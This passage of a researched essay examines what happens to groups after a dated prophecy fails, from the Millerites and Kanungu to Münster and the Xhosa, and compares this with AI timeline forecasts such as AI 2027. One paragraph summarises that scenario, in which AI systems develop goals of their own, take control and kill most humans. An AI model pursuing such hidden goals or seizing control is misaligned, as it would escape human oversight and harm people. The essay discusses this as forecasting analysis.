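*Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly 2025) argues that this is wrong and that groups most commonly break up. One of Kelly's reasons is survivorship bias, which here means judging all groups by those that lasted long enough to be studied. If 100 groups see a prophecy fail and 70 of them break up within weeks, researchers might hear of 10% of those 70 but 60% of the 30 that last. They would then study seven groups that collapsed and 18 that survived, and conclude that 72% of groups survive, when the true figure is 30%.

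Studies that begin before the date avoid much of this bias, but there are too few to establish what usually happens to commitment afterward. Martin's group dissolved, while Jensen's group lasted, as did Chen Tao with fewer members.

Kelly also disputes the facts. Of five groups that Melton cites as survivors, Kelly says that two disintegrated at once, one lost a large share of its members, and the fate of another can't be verified. Dawson lists a Canadian group called the Institute of Applied Metaphysics as having survived "quite well", although his own source said that it no longer existed. If we count that group and Martin's as not having survived, ten of Dawson's 13 did. But Dawson says only that some of the ten survived "for a time", which could also describe a group that collapsed two years later. The dispute is therefore partly about how long a group has to last to count as a survivor.

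Even a high rate of collapse would not show that failed dates cause groups to collapse, because small groups often collapse anyway. Kelly himself cites a historian's finding that local flying-saucer clubs formed and dissolved, some within a few months. As with violence, groups whose dates failed need to be compared with similar groups that never set a date.

Whether commitment survives a missed date also depends on what counts as survival. Either a group or its founding belief can outlast the other, and individuals can take the belief elsewhere or drop it. The followers of William Miller, an American student of the Bible, show how much the definition matters.

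Miller took his date from the book of Daniel, which says that a sanctuary will be purified after 2,300 evenings and mornings. *American Millennialism, Millerites, and Cognitive Dissonance*, a university course page, explains that he read the 2,300 as years and counted from 457 BC. That gives 1843, or 1844 after correcting for the missing year zero. After earlier dates failed, the Millerites, who numbered about 50,000 according to Melton, expected Christ on 22 October 1844. Miller admitted his error after what became known as the Great Disappointment, but many of the others did not. Some set new dates, such as 1854, but fewer people accepted each successive one.

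In Port Gibson, New York, Hiram Edson and his neighbours had waited in his barn until midnight. Some went home at dawn. Edson prayed with the rest and then set out to comfort other believers. On the way he concluded that Miller had been right about the date but wrong about the event. He now believed that Christ had moved into the inner room of the temple in heaven that day to begin new work, rather than leaving the temple to come to earth. The Seventh-day Adventists later adopted this teaching.

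Festinger and his colleagues wrote that the Millerite movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton objects that it has several million members today. Both could be nearly right. When the Seventh-day Adventists organised in 1863, they had about 3,500 members, at most 7% of the 50,000 Millerites. Other Millerites joined other Adventist churches, so the share who kept some form of the belief was higher. But most people who have held Edson's version of the prophecy never experienced the disappointment that led to it.

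Jehovah's Witnesses are a clearer example of one organisation that lasted. *How Prophecy Succeeds* discusses 1914, 1918, 1925 and 1975 as their key dates, and argues that changes in their teaching owe more to new readings of biblical chronology than to failed predictions. These causes are hard to separate, since a failed date is a reason to re-examine the chronology. According to Kelly, Joseph Zygmunt (1970) found that the Witnesses recruited less after the earlier failures, and Richard Singelenberg (1989) found the same among Dutch Witnesses after 1975. Worldwide, the number of active Witnesses dipped slightly in the late 1970s and then grew again. But an organisation can replace the people it loses, so these totals don't show what happened to families that had made sacrifices for 1975.

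### How believers explain a failure

Believers who stay need to account for what went wrong, and how they do so affects how urgent the end still seems. The simplest way is to set a new date, which keeps everyone on alert and puts the leader's reputation at risk again. Claiming that the prophecy came true spiritually carries no such risk, because nobody can check it. Melton thinks that most groups sooner or later settle on a claim of this kind, as Harold Camping did within two days of his predicted date in May 2011.

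In 1814, the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a holy child, Shiloh. Doctors confirmed the pregnancy, but no child arrived, and she died soon afterwards. George Turner explained the failure by teaching that God had taken Shiloh straight from the womb to heaven. Most of her followers stayed. Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, and he lost his credibility when that failed. His rival John Wroe said that the child would return after a testing period of no fixed length, and groups descended from Wroe's followers were presumably still waiting when Melton wrote.

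Another response is to blame human error, which protects God or the spirits but discredits the prophet. Jensen's deputy, Neal Chase, limited the damage to the prophet by distinguishing prophecies, which come from God, from predictions, which are only one person's reading of the Bible. "We can't be false prophets because we don't claim to be prophets," he said.

Believers can also take credit for averting the event, as Martin's did. This explanation is attractive because it turns an embarrassment into an achievement and gives their sacrifices a point. It only works if they thought the catastrophe could be stopped, and nobody can disprove it, since the evidence would look the same if no flood had ever been coming. Jensen said that God had granted a reprieve so that the sect could recruit the 144,000 people mentioned in Revelation. A reprieve keeps followers under pressure because it implies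 that the danger will return.

Jensen and Chase's sect went through twenty dates between 1980 and 1995, two from Jensen and eighteen from Chase with Jensen's approval. Balch and colleagues counted at least seven kinds of explanation for the failures, including the claim that they were tests of faith. Jensen came to call the 1980 date "God's fire drill".

The two leaders behaved much as Festinger predicted. They sent more press releases after each failure, some as far as the Vatican, and in 1994 Chase boasted of "a 100 percent track record". Ordinary members did not do the same. When Jensen predicted that Halley's comet would start to break up over the earth on 29 April 1986, hardly anyone prepared. Some members offered excuses in advance, saying the comet might be another test or that Jensen was only a man. The next morning they went to work as usual.

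By the 1990s the leaders were predicting smaller disasters, mostly the nuclear bombing of New York, and asking less of their followers. In February 1993 terrorists bombed the World Trade Center, though not with a nuclear weapon. Chase claimed that the attack fulfilled a prediction he had made for the previous November, but the old excitement did not return. Members had turned to a choir, a television show and long committee meetings run by parliamentary rules. "I think we're immune to it now," said a former officer of the sect's council. In 1996 the researchers found only one member who still cared much about the dates, and he said he would leave if there was no nuclear war by 2000.

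Repeated dates seem to have made this sect less volatile. Members may have learned from each failure to expect less of the next date, or the people who took dates most seriously may have left, so that only calm ones remained. The excuses members prepared in 1986 suggest that at least some had learned. The sect also had fewer than 90 members on its 1994 list, but people who left in the 1990s gave reasons other than the prophecies, such as doctrinal disputes and the council's meddling in their private lives.

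### The advantage of a shared scripture

In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly finds that groups did better after a failed prophecy if they had taken it from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if they had relied on personal revelation or on a leader who claimed to be divine or psychic.

One reason may be that a calculation leaves more room for honest mistakes. Take a woman who is 90% sure that the Bible foretells the future, and who thinks that if it does, there is an even chance that her preacher has worked out the date correctly. Before the date, she gives a 45% chance to the Bible being right and the preacher wrong, and 10% to the Bible being no guide at all. Once the date has passed, only those two possibilities remain, so she should still be about 82% sure of the Bible (45 ÷ 55). A man who is 90% sure that a medium hears from real spirits and, if she does, 95% sure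 that they have given her the right date should lose much more of his trust. It should fall to about 31% (4.5 ÷ 14.5), because he gave only a 4.5% chance to the spirits being real and the date being wrong.

Followers can also repair a failed prophecy more easily when it comes from a shared book. Edson could reread the Bible without waiting for Miller, whereas Martin's followers depended on her for the next message. Jensen's followers could fall back on the basic Baha'i teachings, which were more than a century old and contained nothing about 29 April. During the summer of 1980 they began to say that preparing for war had distracted them from those teachings.

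Kelly's finding may partly reflect other differences between the groups. A prophet who preaches from the Bible can draw on existing congregations, whose families have known each other for years, and such groups might hold together whatever the source of the date. But a shared scripture also makes it easier to leave, because a disappointed believer can take the same faith to another church. Florence Houteff took her 1959 date from the Bible, and most of her followers left her for good.

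## When a failed date has been followed by violence or ruin

Most people who live through a failed prophecy go to work the next morning, as Jensen's followers did after the comet. The exceptions are rare but terrible, and one killed almost as many people as Jonestown. In each case, it matters whether the drastic acts came before the date, on it or afterwards.

### The fire at Kanungu

Credonia Mwerinde used to sell banana wine in Kanungu, a small town in south-western Uganda. In the late 1980s she joined a circle of visionaries who said the Virgin Mary was warning them about the end of the world. In 1989 she recruited Joseph Kibwetere, a former schools supervisor with political connections, and several Catholic priests. Their Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God taught that three days of darkness would come before the end, and that only people inside its camps would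 be safe, as Noah's family had been in the ark.

The fullest official account is the Uganda Human Rights Commission's *The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God Indicted* (2002). Its investigators found that members had to sell their property and hand over the money. The leaders also burned members' clothes, sent husbands, wives and children to different camps, and made ordinary members communicate by signs. *Apocalypse in Uganda* (Mayer 2005), a review of a book by Bernard Atuhaire, who lost several relatives in the movement, describes daily prayers from 3 a.m. to 8 a.m. and from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m. Land provided work and family standing in Uganda, so members who had sold theirs had little to go back to.

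Some members left anyway. Paul Ikazire, one of the priests, left in February 1994. The leaders told their followers that he would die in August 1996, but he was still alive at 82 when the Commission wrote its report. By 1999 four of the movement's twelve "disciples" had left.

According to Walliss, the leaders predicted that the world would end at the close of 1992, then of 1995, and finally on 31 December 1999. Nobody has connected any killings with the first two failures. For the third date, *Marys Flames* (Opolot and Musoke, 2001) reports that the darkness was supposed to begin on 29 December. When the new year arrived as usual, Mwerinde said that the Virgin would appear with a message between 6 and 18 March. In Walliss's version, the Virgin had postponed the end itself to 17 March.

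The new promise satisfied only some members, and many wanted their money back. Mwerinde said the Virgin would refund it, and reportedly asked her priests to write down the names of the discontented. Witnesses said that the leaders called people who complained to a meeting, and that nobody saw those people again. Anyone who asked about them was told that they had moved to another camp or that the Virgin had taken them to heaven.

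In early March the leaders began closing the movement down. They sold cows worth about 300,000 shillings for 100,000 or less, settled their debts, paid their taxes and left the title deed to their land with the police. On 17 March several hundred members gathered in a building at the Kanungu headquarters. Someone nailed the doors and windows shut, and a fire killed everyone inside. Mayer thinks they went in believing it was their shelter for the three days of darkness. In the following weeks the police dug up hundreds more bodies at houses the movement had used.

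Estimates of the death toll range from about 780, in Mayer's *The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God* (2001), to the Commission's 1,000. They differ almost entirely in how many people died in the fire. Mayer counts 444 bodies from four other sites, and the Commission's figures for those sites (153, 155, 81 and 55) add up to the same number. Mayer's total therefore leaves about 336 deaths at Kanungu, which fits the "more than 300" that Vick's *Silent Apocalypse of a Ugandan Cult* (2000) reported two days after the fire. The Commission assumed more than 500. If the lower total is right, more than half of the dead were not in the burning building, so the date of the fire cannot explain most of the deaths.

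### How much of the story is secure

The usual explanation is that the date failed, members demanded refunds, and the leaders killed those who complained and then everyone else. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for each step.

Many people in Kanungu already believed that members had demanded refunds before any member described this. Nando Times' *Ugandan cult survivor says mass killings came amid skepticism* (2000) identifies the first member to do so as Peter Ahimbisibwe, a 17-year-old survivor who spoke more than two weeks after the fire. He may have known about the demand first-hand, or he may have been repeating what everyone around him was saying. The demand also doesn't easily explain the deaths of children, who had no land to reclaim but made up 131 of the 308 dead at the two sites with the most bodies. The leaders may have killed them along with their parents to keep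 the murders secret.

The members may not have thought a date had failed. Mayer notes that some researchers give the end of 1999 little importance and believe the movement expected the world to end before the close of 2000. A farewell letter from Elly Baryaruha, a retired army lieutenant, supports this view. He wrote to his brother shortly before leaving for Kanungu that "there will never be the year 2001". He may have accepted a corrected date after the first one failed, but he plainly still believed the prophecy.

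The timing of the killings is also disputed. Witnesses at one farm said the bodies were too fresh to have been in the ground for a month, which would place those deaths after the failed date. Other reports suggest that bodies had accumulated at the camps over several years. If so, the failure of the prophecy cannot have started the killing. Vokes, an anthropologist who did research in the area, found further graves. In one essay he declined to say whether the fire was suicide or murder, and in his 2009 book, *Ghosts of Kanungu*, he argues that the people in the pits had died of malaria.

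Nobody knows for certain what happened to the leaders. The Commission suspected that they did not believe their own teaching. Mayer thinks they probably died in the fire, which would be unlikely behaviour for swindlers, but most of the bodies there were too badly burned to identify. Vokes (2013), in *Epilogue*, reports that nobody had been held accountable for the deaths more than eight years later, and Mwine-Mugaju (2020) reported that the leaders' whereabouts were still unknown. Scholars also disagree about the wider causes. Katumusiime (2023), in *Beyond Religio-Cultural Violence*, objects to accounts that trace the deaths to the region's ethnic and religious traditions, and looks to its political history instead.

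### When disappointment feels like a siege

Cognitive dissonance alone doesn't explain killing well, since so many disappointed believers relieve it with a new date or a spiritual interpretation. The article *Violence and New Religious Movements* argues that dissonance became lethal in Peoples Temple and Aum Shinrikyo when it combined with "perceived pressure", a feeling, accurate or not, that enemies are closing in or that time is running out.

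On this argument, a leader whose promises no longer match events can change the teaching, explain the events away, or act to make events fit the teaching. If the promised end has not come, he may conclude that he and his followers have to bring it about themselves. He can try the milder options first if he has plenty of time, but he may feel he has no time for them if he thinks the government is about to shut the group down. His choice depends on how threatened he feels, so a visit from a congressman could affect it as much as the arrival of an army would.

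This would help explain why similar setbacks lead to such different results. But researchers usually infer what a leader felt after they know what he did. If they find perceived pressure in every violent group and infer from peaceful groups' calm that they felt none, no case can count against the theory. Testing it requires evidence from before the violence, such as letters or recorded sermons. The two cases are also imperfect examples of a failed date. Jones had promised a safe community rather than an end on a particular day, and the war Asahara predicted was not yet due.

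Uganda would be a better test, because a date does seem to have passed there. The movement's opponents among Catholic clergy and members' families were scattered and mostly ineffective. Its leaders also courted officials. They put camps near police posts, voted for the government's candidates and supplied two nuns as domestic servants to an assistant district commissioner. On the day of the fire, he was travelling to Kanungu for a farewell party the leaders had organised for him. Any pressure the leaders felt probably came from their own members, though Mayer mentions that reports of abuses may have been reaching the capital. Angry members could count as perceived pressure under the theory, but there is no record of what Mwerinde was thinking. If the Commission is right that she didn't believe the prophecy, she had no dissonance to relieve, though she still had a debt she could not pay.

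### Bohemia, 1420

The Taborites were the radical wing of a movement that formed in Bohemia after a church council burned the reformer Jan Hus in 1415. In the winter of 1419 to 1420, some of their preachers announced that God would destroy the wicked between 10 and 14 February, and that only five towns that had sided with reform would survive. Peasants sold their farms, often cheaply, and set out for the towns with their families.

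When the predicted days passed quietly, the preachers taught that Christ had already come in secret, like a thief in the night. They said the faithful had to clear the earth of sinners with the sword before he showed himself openly. On 21 February, a week after the last predicted day, a band of radicals seized the town of Ústí. They soon moved to a stronger site nearby, which they named Tábor.

The Taborites made their ruinous sacrifices before the date, and the call to kill came mainly after it. This case fits the idea that disappointed believers will try to bring about the end themselves better than any other. But the Taborites also had enemies who meant to destroy them. Catholics at the mining town of Kutná Hora had been throwing captured reformers down mine shafts since the autumn of 1419, and on 1 March 1420 the pope proclaimed a crusade. Reformers had thrown Prague councillors out of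 a window in July 1419 and fought royal troops that November, before any date had failed. They would probably have had to fight in 1420 whatever the preachers had said about February. The failed prophecy more likely affected whom they felt free to kill. Even that is uncertain, because much of what we know about the sermons comes from the preachers' opponents.

### Münster, 1534

Melchior Hoffman, a furrier turned preacher, expected Christ to return in 1533 and make Strasbourg the new Jerusalem. He let the authorities there arrest him and waited in prison. He had told his Anabaptist followers (Christians who baptised adults) not to take up arms. The year passed, and Jan Matthys, a baker from Haarlem, won over many of them with a more aggressive message. He moved the new Jerusalem to Münster, in north-western Germany, and said that the rest of the world would perish by Easter 1534.

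Anabaptists won control of Münster's council that February. Within days they drove out everyone who refused baptism, and the local bishop began a siege. Matthys confiscated money and put a blacksmith to death for criticising him. The seizure of power and the first killing came before Easter but after Hoffman's date had failed. That failure may have contributed to both by opening the way for a rival who promised action.

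On the predicted date, Easter Sunday, 5 April, Matthys rode out against the besiegers with a small band, apparently confident that God would protect him, and they killed him. Jan Bockelson, a young tailor from Leiden, succeeded him, introduced polygamy, made himself king and executed people who resisted. In December 1534 the city's chief preacher, Bernhard Rothmann, published a pamphlet telling believers that the time for vengeance had come.

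The siege makes it hard to say how much of this the failed date caused. An army outside the walls gave Bockelson a reason to demand obedience, and hunger made people desperate. He also set another date, promising that God would rescue the city by Easter 1535 and saying that the people could burn him in the marketplace if it did not happen. When Easter passed without a rescue, he said he had meant a spiritual one. The city fell in June, and the besiegers killed many of the survivors.

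### The Xhosa, 1856 to 1857

In about April 1856, Nongqawuse began to prophesy that the dead would rise and bring healthy new cattle if the Xhosa slaughtered their herds. Her uncle Mhlakaza carried the message to the chiefs, and Sarhili, the most senior of them, supported it. The Xhosa who obeyed had reasons to listen. They had lost a long war against the British in 1853, and a lung disease brought from Europe was killing their cattle. A farmer who expected to lose his herd anyway gave up less by slaughtering it.

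The first dates passed later that year without result. Believers said this was because some people had sold or hidden their animals instead of killing them, and that the dead would not come until everyone obeyed. Each failure therefore became a reason to kill more, and the slaughter increased until 18 February 1857, when the sun was supposed to turn red and the dead to rise. By then the Xhosa had killed some 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people starved, and tens of thousands more sought work in the Cape Colony. The colony's governor, George Grey, used the disaster to break the chiefs' power and take much of their land.

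The drastic conduct came before the final date, but largely after earlier dates had failed. This is stronger evidence that failure can deepen commitment than anything seen in Dorothy Martin's group. But the explanation given for the failure happened to call for killing more cattle. If Mhlakaza had said that the dead were delayed until the next generation, people might have kept their remaining cattle.

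Grey suspected that the chiefs were starving their people to force them into war, but no such attack came. According to the prophecy, the risen dead would do the fighting, and the living had only to prepare for them. Believers threatened neighbours who kept their herds, and hungry people stole cattle after the last date, but those who had obeyed the prophecy suffered most of the harm.

### The Morrisites, 1861 to 1862

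Joseph Morris, an English convert to Mormonism, thought that Brigham Young could not be a true prophet because he produced so few revelations. *Prophecy Fails Again & Again* (Halford, Anderson and Clark, 1981) reports that Morris received 250 revelations in 13 months at Kington Fort, a settlement about 35 miles north of Salt Lake City. More than 30 of his prophecies failed or went unfulfilled in that time.

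In March 1861 he told his followers not to plant crops, because deliverance would come soon. In August he said it would come that autumn. His revelations grew more exact as the weather turned cold. On four days in December he promised deliverance within a day or two, and on 31 December he told people to settle their accounts and expect the Lord the next day. Nothing happened on New Year's Day. Food and fuel were short and many families were living in tents, but most stayed.

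Members may have stayed for reasons that had little to do with faith. They had given all their property to the church and could take none of it with them if they left. Faithful Morrisites threatened to kill deserters, though they seem never to have done so. Many members were recent immigrants who spoke little English, and they believed that Mormon leaders had forbidden people to associate with deserters. Halford and colleagues also credit daily public testimony and ritual. On 30 May 1862 the community staged an elaborate pageant called the Foreshadowing, after which Christ was to appear within two or three days.

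During the first half of 1862 Morris organised an armed force of 142 men. His followers caught and imprisoned three dissenters, one of whom had left with the horses and wagon he had contributed. A judge ordered their release and Morris's arrest, and in June a posse of 300 armed men surrounded the fort. When Morris ignored an order to surrender, the posse opened fire with cannon. The Morrisites shot back, and Morris died on the third day as they were surrendering.

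The posse began the fighting about two weeks after the last failed date, over the prisoners rather than the prophecy. Disappointment may still have contributed, if it was why the three men left. The group survived the failure on New Year's Day, and members were still eager enough in May to put on the pageant. The Morrisite church, though divided, lasted into the 1940s.

### Is a discredited prophecy a warning sign?

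The Canadian Security Intelligence Service warns that a group whose prophecy has failed may respond to the humiliation "by violently introducing its vision". The Taborites fit this description. If the killings in Uganda followed the failed date, they look more like an attempt to hide the failure than to carry out a vision, because the leaders buried the victims in secret. The Morrisites took prisoners because members were leaving with property. In both the Ugandan group and the Morrisites, the dangerous quarrel was over who could leave and what they could take, so an officer watching for an attack on outsiders would have missed it.

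Treating every failed date as a warning of violence would also produce too many false alarms. It would have raised an alarm in Uganda after 1992 and 1995, some thirty times at Kington Fort, and twenty times for Jensen's harmless sect in Montana. Even if a failed date made violence ten times as likely, raising the risk from one in 1,000 to one in 100, 99 out of 100 alarms would be false. The same paper's warning against hasty action by the authorities "when its grandiose apocalyptic scenario appears discredited" is easier to defend. Sending a posse with cannon two weeks after a failed Second Coming is a good example of what to avoid, and following the warning has little downside.

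A failed date may still be a reason to look more closely. In Uganda there was more specific evidence. A village chairman, Gregory Katureebe, arrested men he caught digging grave-like pits behind the house of Dominic Kataribabo, one of the priests. Kataribabo said that one pit was for a toilet and the other for a bathroom. The police later dug up 155 bodies at his home. The camp also sold its cattle at a third of their value and handed its title deed to the police, which was odd even for a group that expected the end.

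### What the five cases share

Five conditions might help to turn a failed date into a disaster. The table compares the cases on each.

| | Uganda | Taborites | Münster | Xhosa | Morrisites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Followers could not leave or recover what they gave** | Largely; a few left with nothing | Partly; many had sold their farms | Yes, during the siege | Yes; the cattle were dead | Largely; leavers lost their property |
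| **Leader's standing rested on the prediction** | Yes | Partly; several preachers shared it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Arms or other means** | A sealed building and fire | An army | City walls and cannon | Weapons, but no attack on the British | 142 armed men |
| **Isolation** | Strong | Weak | Strong, during the siege | Weak | Strong |
| **Doctrine let believers bring the end about** | Not in its known teaching | Yes, mainly after the date failed | Increasingly, after the date failed | Yes, by sacrifice | No; Christ would do it |

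Irrecoverable loss is the most consistent of the five. It commits people to the prophecy and gives those who stop believing a reason to demand something back. Ordinarily, disappointed believers can go home, and the group shrinks quietly. At Kanungu and Kington Fort, people who wanted to leave also had a claim on the leaders, who could not or would not meet it.

A doctrine that lets believers bring about the end seems to affect what kind of disaster follows more than whether one happens. The Taborites killed people because they thought sinners were the last obstacle, while the Xhosa killed cattle because they thought it was disobedience over cattle. Weapons also seem to affect the kind of disaster more than whether one happens. A group needs weapons to fight an army, but people can starve themselves without any, and the killers in Uganda needed little more than nails and fuel.

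These five cases were chosen because they ended badly, so they can't show how often a failed date leads to violence or ruin. They also can't show that the five conditions are unusual, since many peaceful communes hold property in common and depend on a single prophet.

Some of the peaceful groups described earlier allow a rough comparison with the violent ones. Chen Tao's leader had committed himself completely to a date, but the group had no known arms and its members could still go home. Most of Jensen's followers in Montana had jobs and houses to return to. Neither group had arms, a duty to bring on the end, or barriers to leaving, so the comparison can't show which of these differences kept them peaceful.

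## Are AI forecasts for 2027 or 2030 like dated prophecies?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research organisation, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years. A headline in the business magazine *Inc* later described it as a prediction that AI would end humanity in 2027. The team had made a different and much less certain claim, and has since revised its estimates about six times.

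### A scenario named after a year

In the story, AI systems take over nearly all the coding at the leading American company in early 2027 and then speed up the research that produces their successors. By the end of the year, AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. There are signs that the systems have goals of their own, and a committee of managers and officials must decide whether to slow down while China is only a few months behind. If the committee votes to race on, AI ends up running almost everything, and in 2030 it kills nearly all humans with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, the company finds a safer way to build its systems, which turn out to be trustworthy.

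Eli Lifland, one of the main writers of *AI 2027*, says in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that the team wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made the forecasters look more confident than they were. The year in the title is when AI becomes superhuman. The deaths come three years later, and only in one ending. Journalists easily lose these details. *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal reporter's explainer in the Hindustan Times, puts the extermination in the mid-2030s.

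The team's middle estimate was not 2027 either. When the project began, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2027, meaning that he saw an even chance of AGI arriving by then. *Introducing AI 2027*, Astral Codex Ten's launch post, explains that his median had since moved to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, "and because it would be annoying to change".

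A forecaster's most likely year for AGI and her median year can be far apart. Suppose that in early 2025 she gives a 10% chance to AGI arriving by the end of 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years and "never". Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives a 70% chance that it will end without AGI, and her median is in 2029.

### Six revisions in nineteen months

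The table tracks Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecast dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Estimates at publication |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, partly corrections to the team's model |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the story; early results from a new model |
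| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished new model |
| April 2026 | About 18 months sooner | About 18 months sooner | AI improved at long coding tasks faster than expected |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner | Two new methods of estimation gave similar answers |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the team | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the team | Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research |

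The dates up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The later rows come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026). Kokotajlo and Lifland had both changed their forecasts much more before *AI 2027* appeared. Kokotajlo's answers to a forecasting question in 2018 imply a median of about 2070, and by the end of 2022 his median was 2027. Lifland's median was still 2060 in 2021.

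The most important evidence behind the November update came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Kokotajlo's August forecast had given AI less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress that much by November.

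The team's main forecast in November was for the "superhuman AI researcher", a milestone that comes before AGI. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put even odds on this happening before 2029. By November, the whole team thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work down.

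### Dates from inside the companies, and from outside

AI companies have named dates too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's expectation that "powerful AI" would exist by early 2027. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, defines the term precisely enough to test the prediction, and puts the chance of it coming true at about 6%.

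In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. In a post quoted in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on controlling future AI systems, agreed with him within minutes. He put the risk of extinction at more than 10% over the next decade.

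Newspapers printed the two statements side by side, but they are different kinds of claim. Coxon gave a deadline without a probability. His "could" might mean 1% or 50%, so humanity's survival to 2031 would not prove his statement wrong. Hubinger gave a probability, with a deadline of 2036. If we spread a 10% risk evenly over those ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is about 4% (1 − 0.9^0.43, because 4.3 of the ten years fall before then), so survival to 2031 would be very little evidence about whether Hubinger was right.

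Forecasters outside the companies mostly expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Respondents considered a commercial AI system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

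The assumption makes the dates look earlier than they are. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Likewise, the experts' 25% conditional chance of AGI by 2039 becomes 20%.

Different definitions cannot explain the gap between 2050 and the late 2020s, because the AI Futures Project has the earlier forecast even though it measures AI against top experts and the panel measures it against good professionals. Some of the gap may come from timing, since the panel answered six months before the METR report. The panel also had to allow for wars, regulation and anything else that might delay AI, while the AI Futures Project has assumed since August that AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible. But most of the gap is probably a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

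### The resemblance to prophecy

Some of the people making these forecasts think the danger is now very near. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Most people who worry about AI takeover still think it is more likely years away than months, but even an end a few years away is close enough to affect what people do now.

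The forecasters are also a small circle. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, another of the three people whose alarm Mother Jones quotes. People in such a circle can pass on urgency along with evidence, and Lifland once tried to correct for that. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought AI safety attracted people inclined to believe in them. In mid-2024 his median moved from 2038 to 2035, which he attributes at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. The change wasn't necessarily a mistake, since they may have had good arguments, but outsiders can't tell how much of it was due to those arguments rather than social influence.

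The science writer Philip Ball objects to the public's trust in insiders. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), he complained that journalists had hardly asked how Coxon and Hubinger knew what they claimed to know. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. If he is right, insiders have something like the charismatic authority that Weber described, since their audience credits them with insight that ordinary people lack.

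The evidence that insiders forecast better is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that someone can publish good research on one type of algorithm without being good at predicting the whole field. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Those questions also covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear war, so an expert advantage in AI alone might not have shown up.

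The year 2027 has also become a slogan. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had presented 2027 as a confident prediction and had then compared it, the team's most likely year, with a new median, which made the team seem to have pushed its forecast back further than it had. The *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Yet the team itself subtitled its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and many more people will see that subtitle than the probabilities in the text.

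People who read only headlines saw the date move from 2027 to 2030 and back to 2027, which looks like a prophet recalculating. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus approvingly quotes the technology writer Casey Mock, who says that such forecasts have been "nearly without exception, wrong".

### Where the resemblance breaks down

Kokotajlo and Lifland differ from prophets mainly because they publish their reasoning in enough detail for strangers to find mistakes in it. They also changed their dates before the deadline, whereas prophets usually set a new date because the old one has passed. They moved their dates later during 2025 and sooner during 2026, while 2027 was still in the future, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) independently records the same change of direction. Revising a date early isn't enough to distinguish them from prophets, though,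 since Asahara also brought his war forward.

In his August estimate for the automation of coding, for example, Kokotajlo judged that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast as they would be unaided, a gain of 1. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to about 20 times the unaided speed, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, which gives the spring of 2028. If the present speed is instead 1.04 times the unaided speed, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, it takes nearly nine doublings, which gives the spring of 2030. Camping's followers could also check his arithmetic, but it relied on a date for Noah's flood that no measurement could have changed.

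Checks on the team's forecasts have led to revisions. An outside critic reviewed the code of the team's first model and found errors, some of which the team admitted. In July 2025, Lifland pushed his median back by two years, partly because of corrections to the model. The team also compares its own story with real events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the measurable parts of the real world were moving at about 65% of the story's pace. By August, with more data, they had raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

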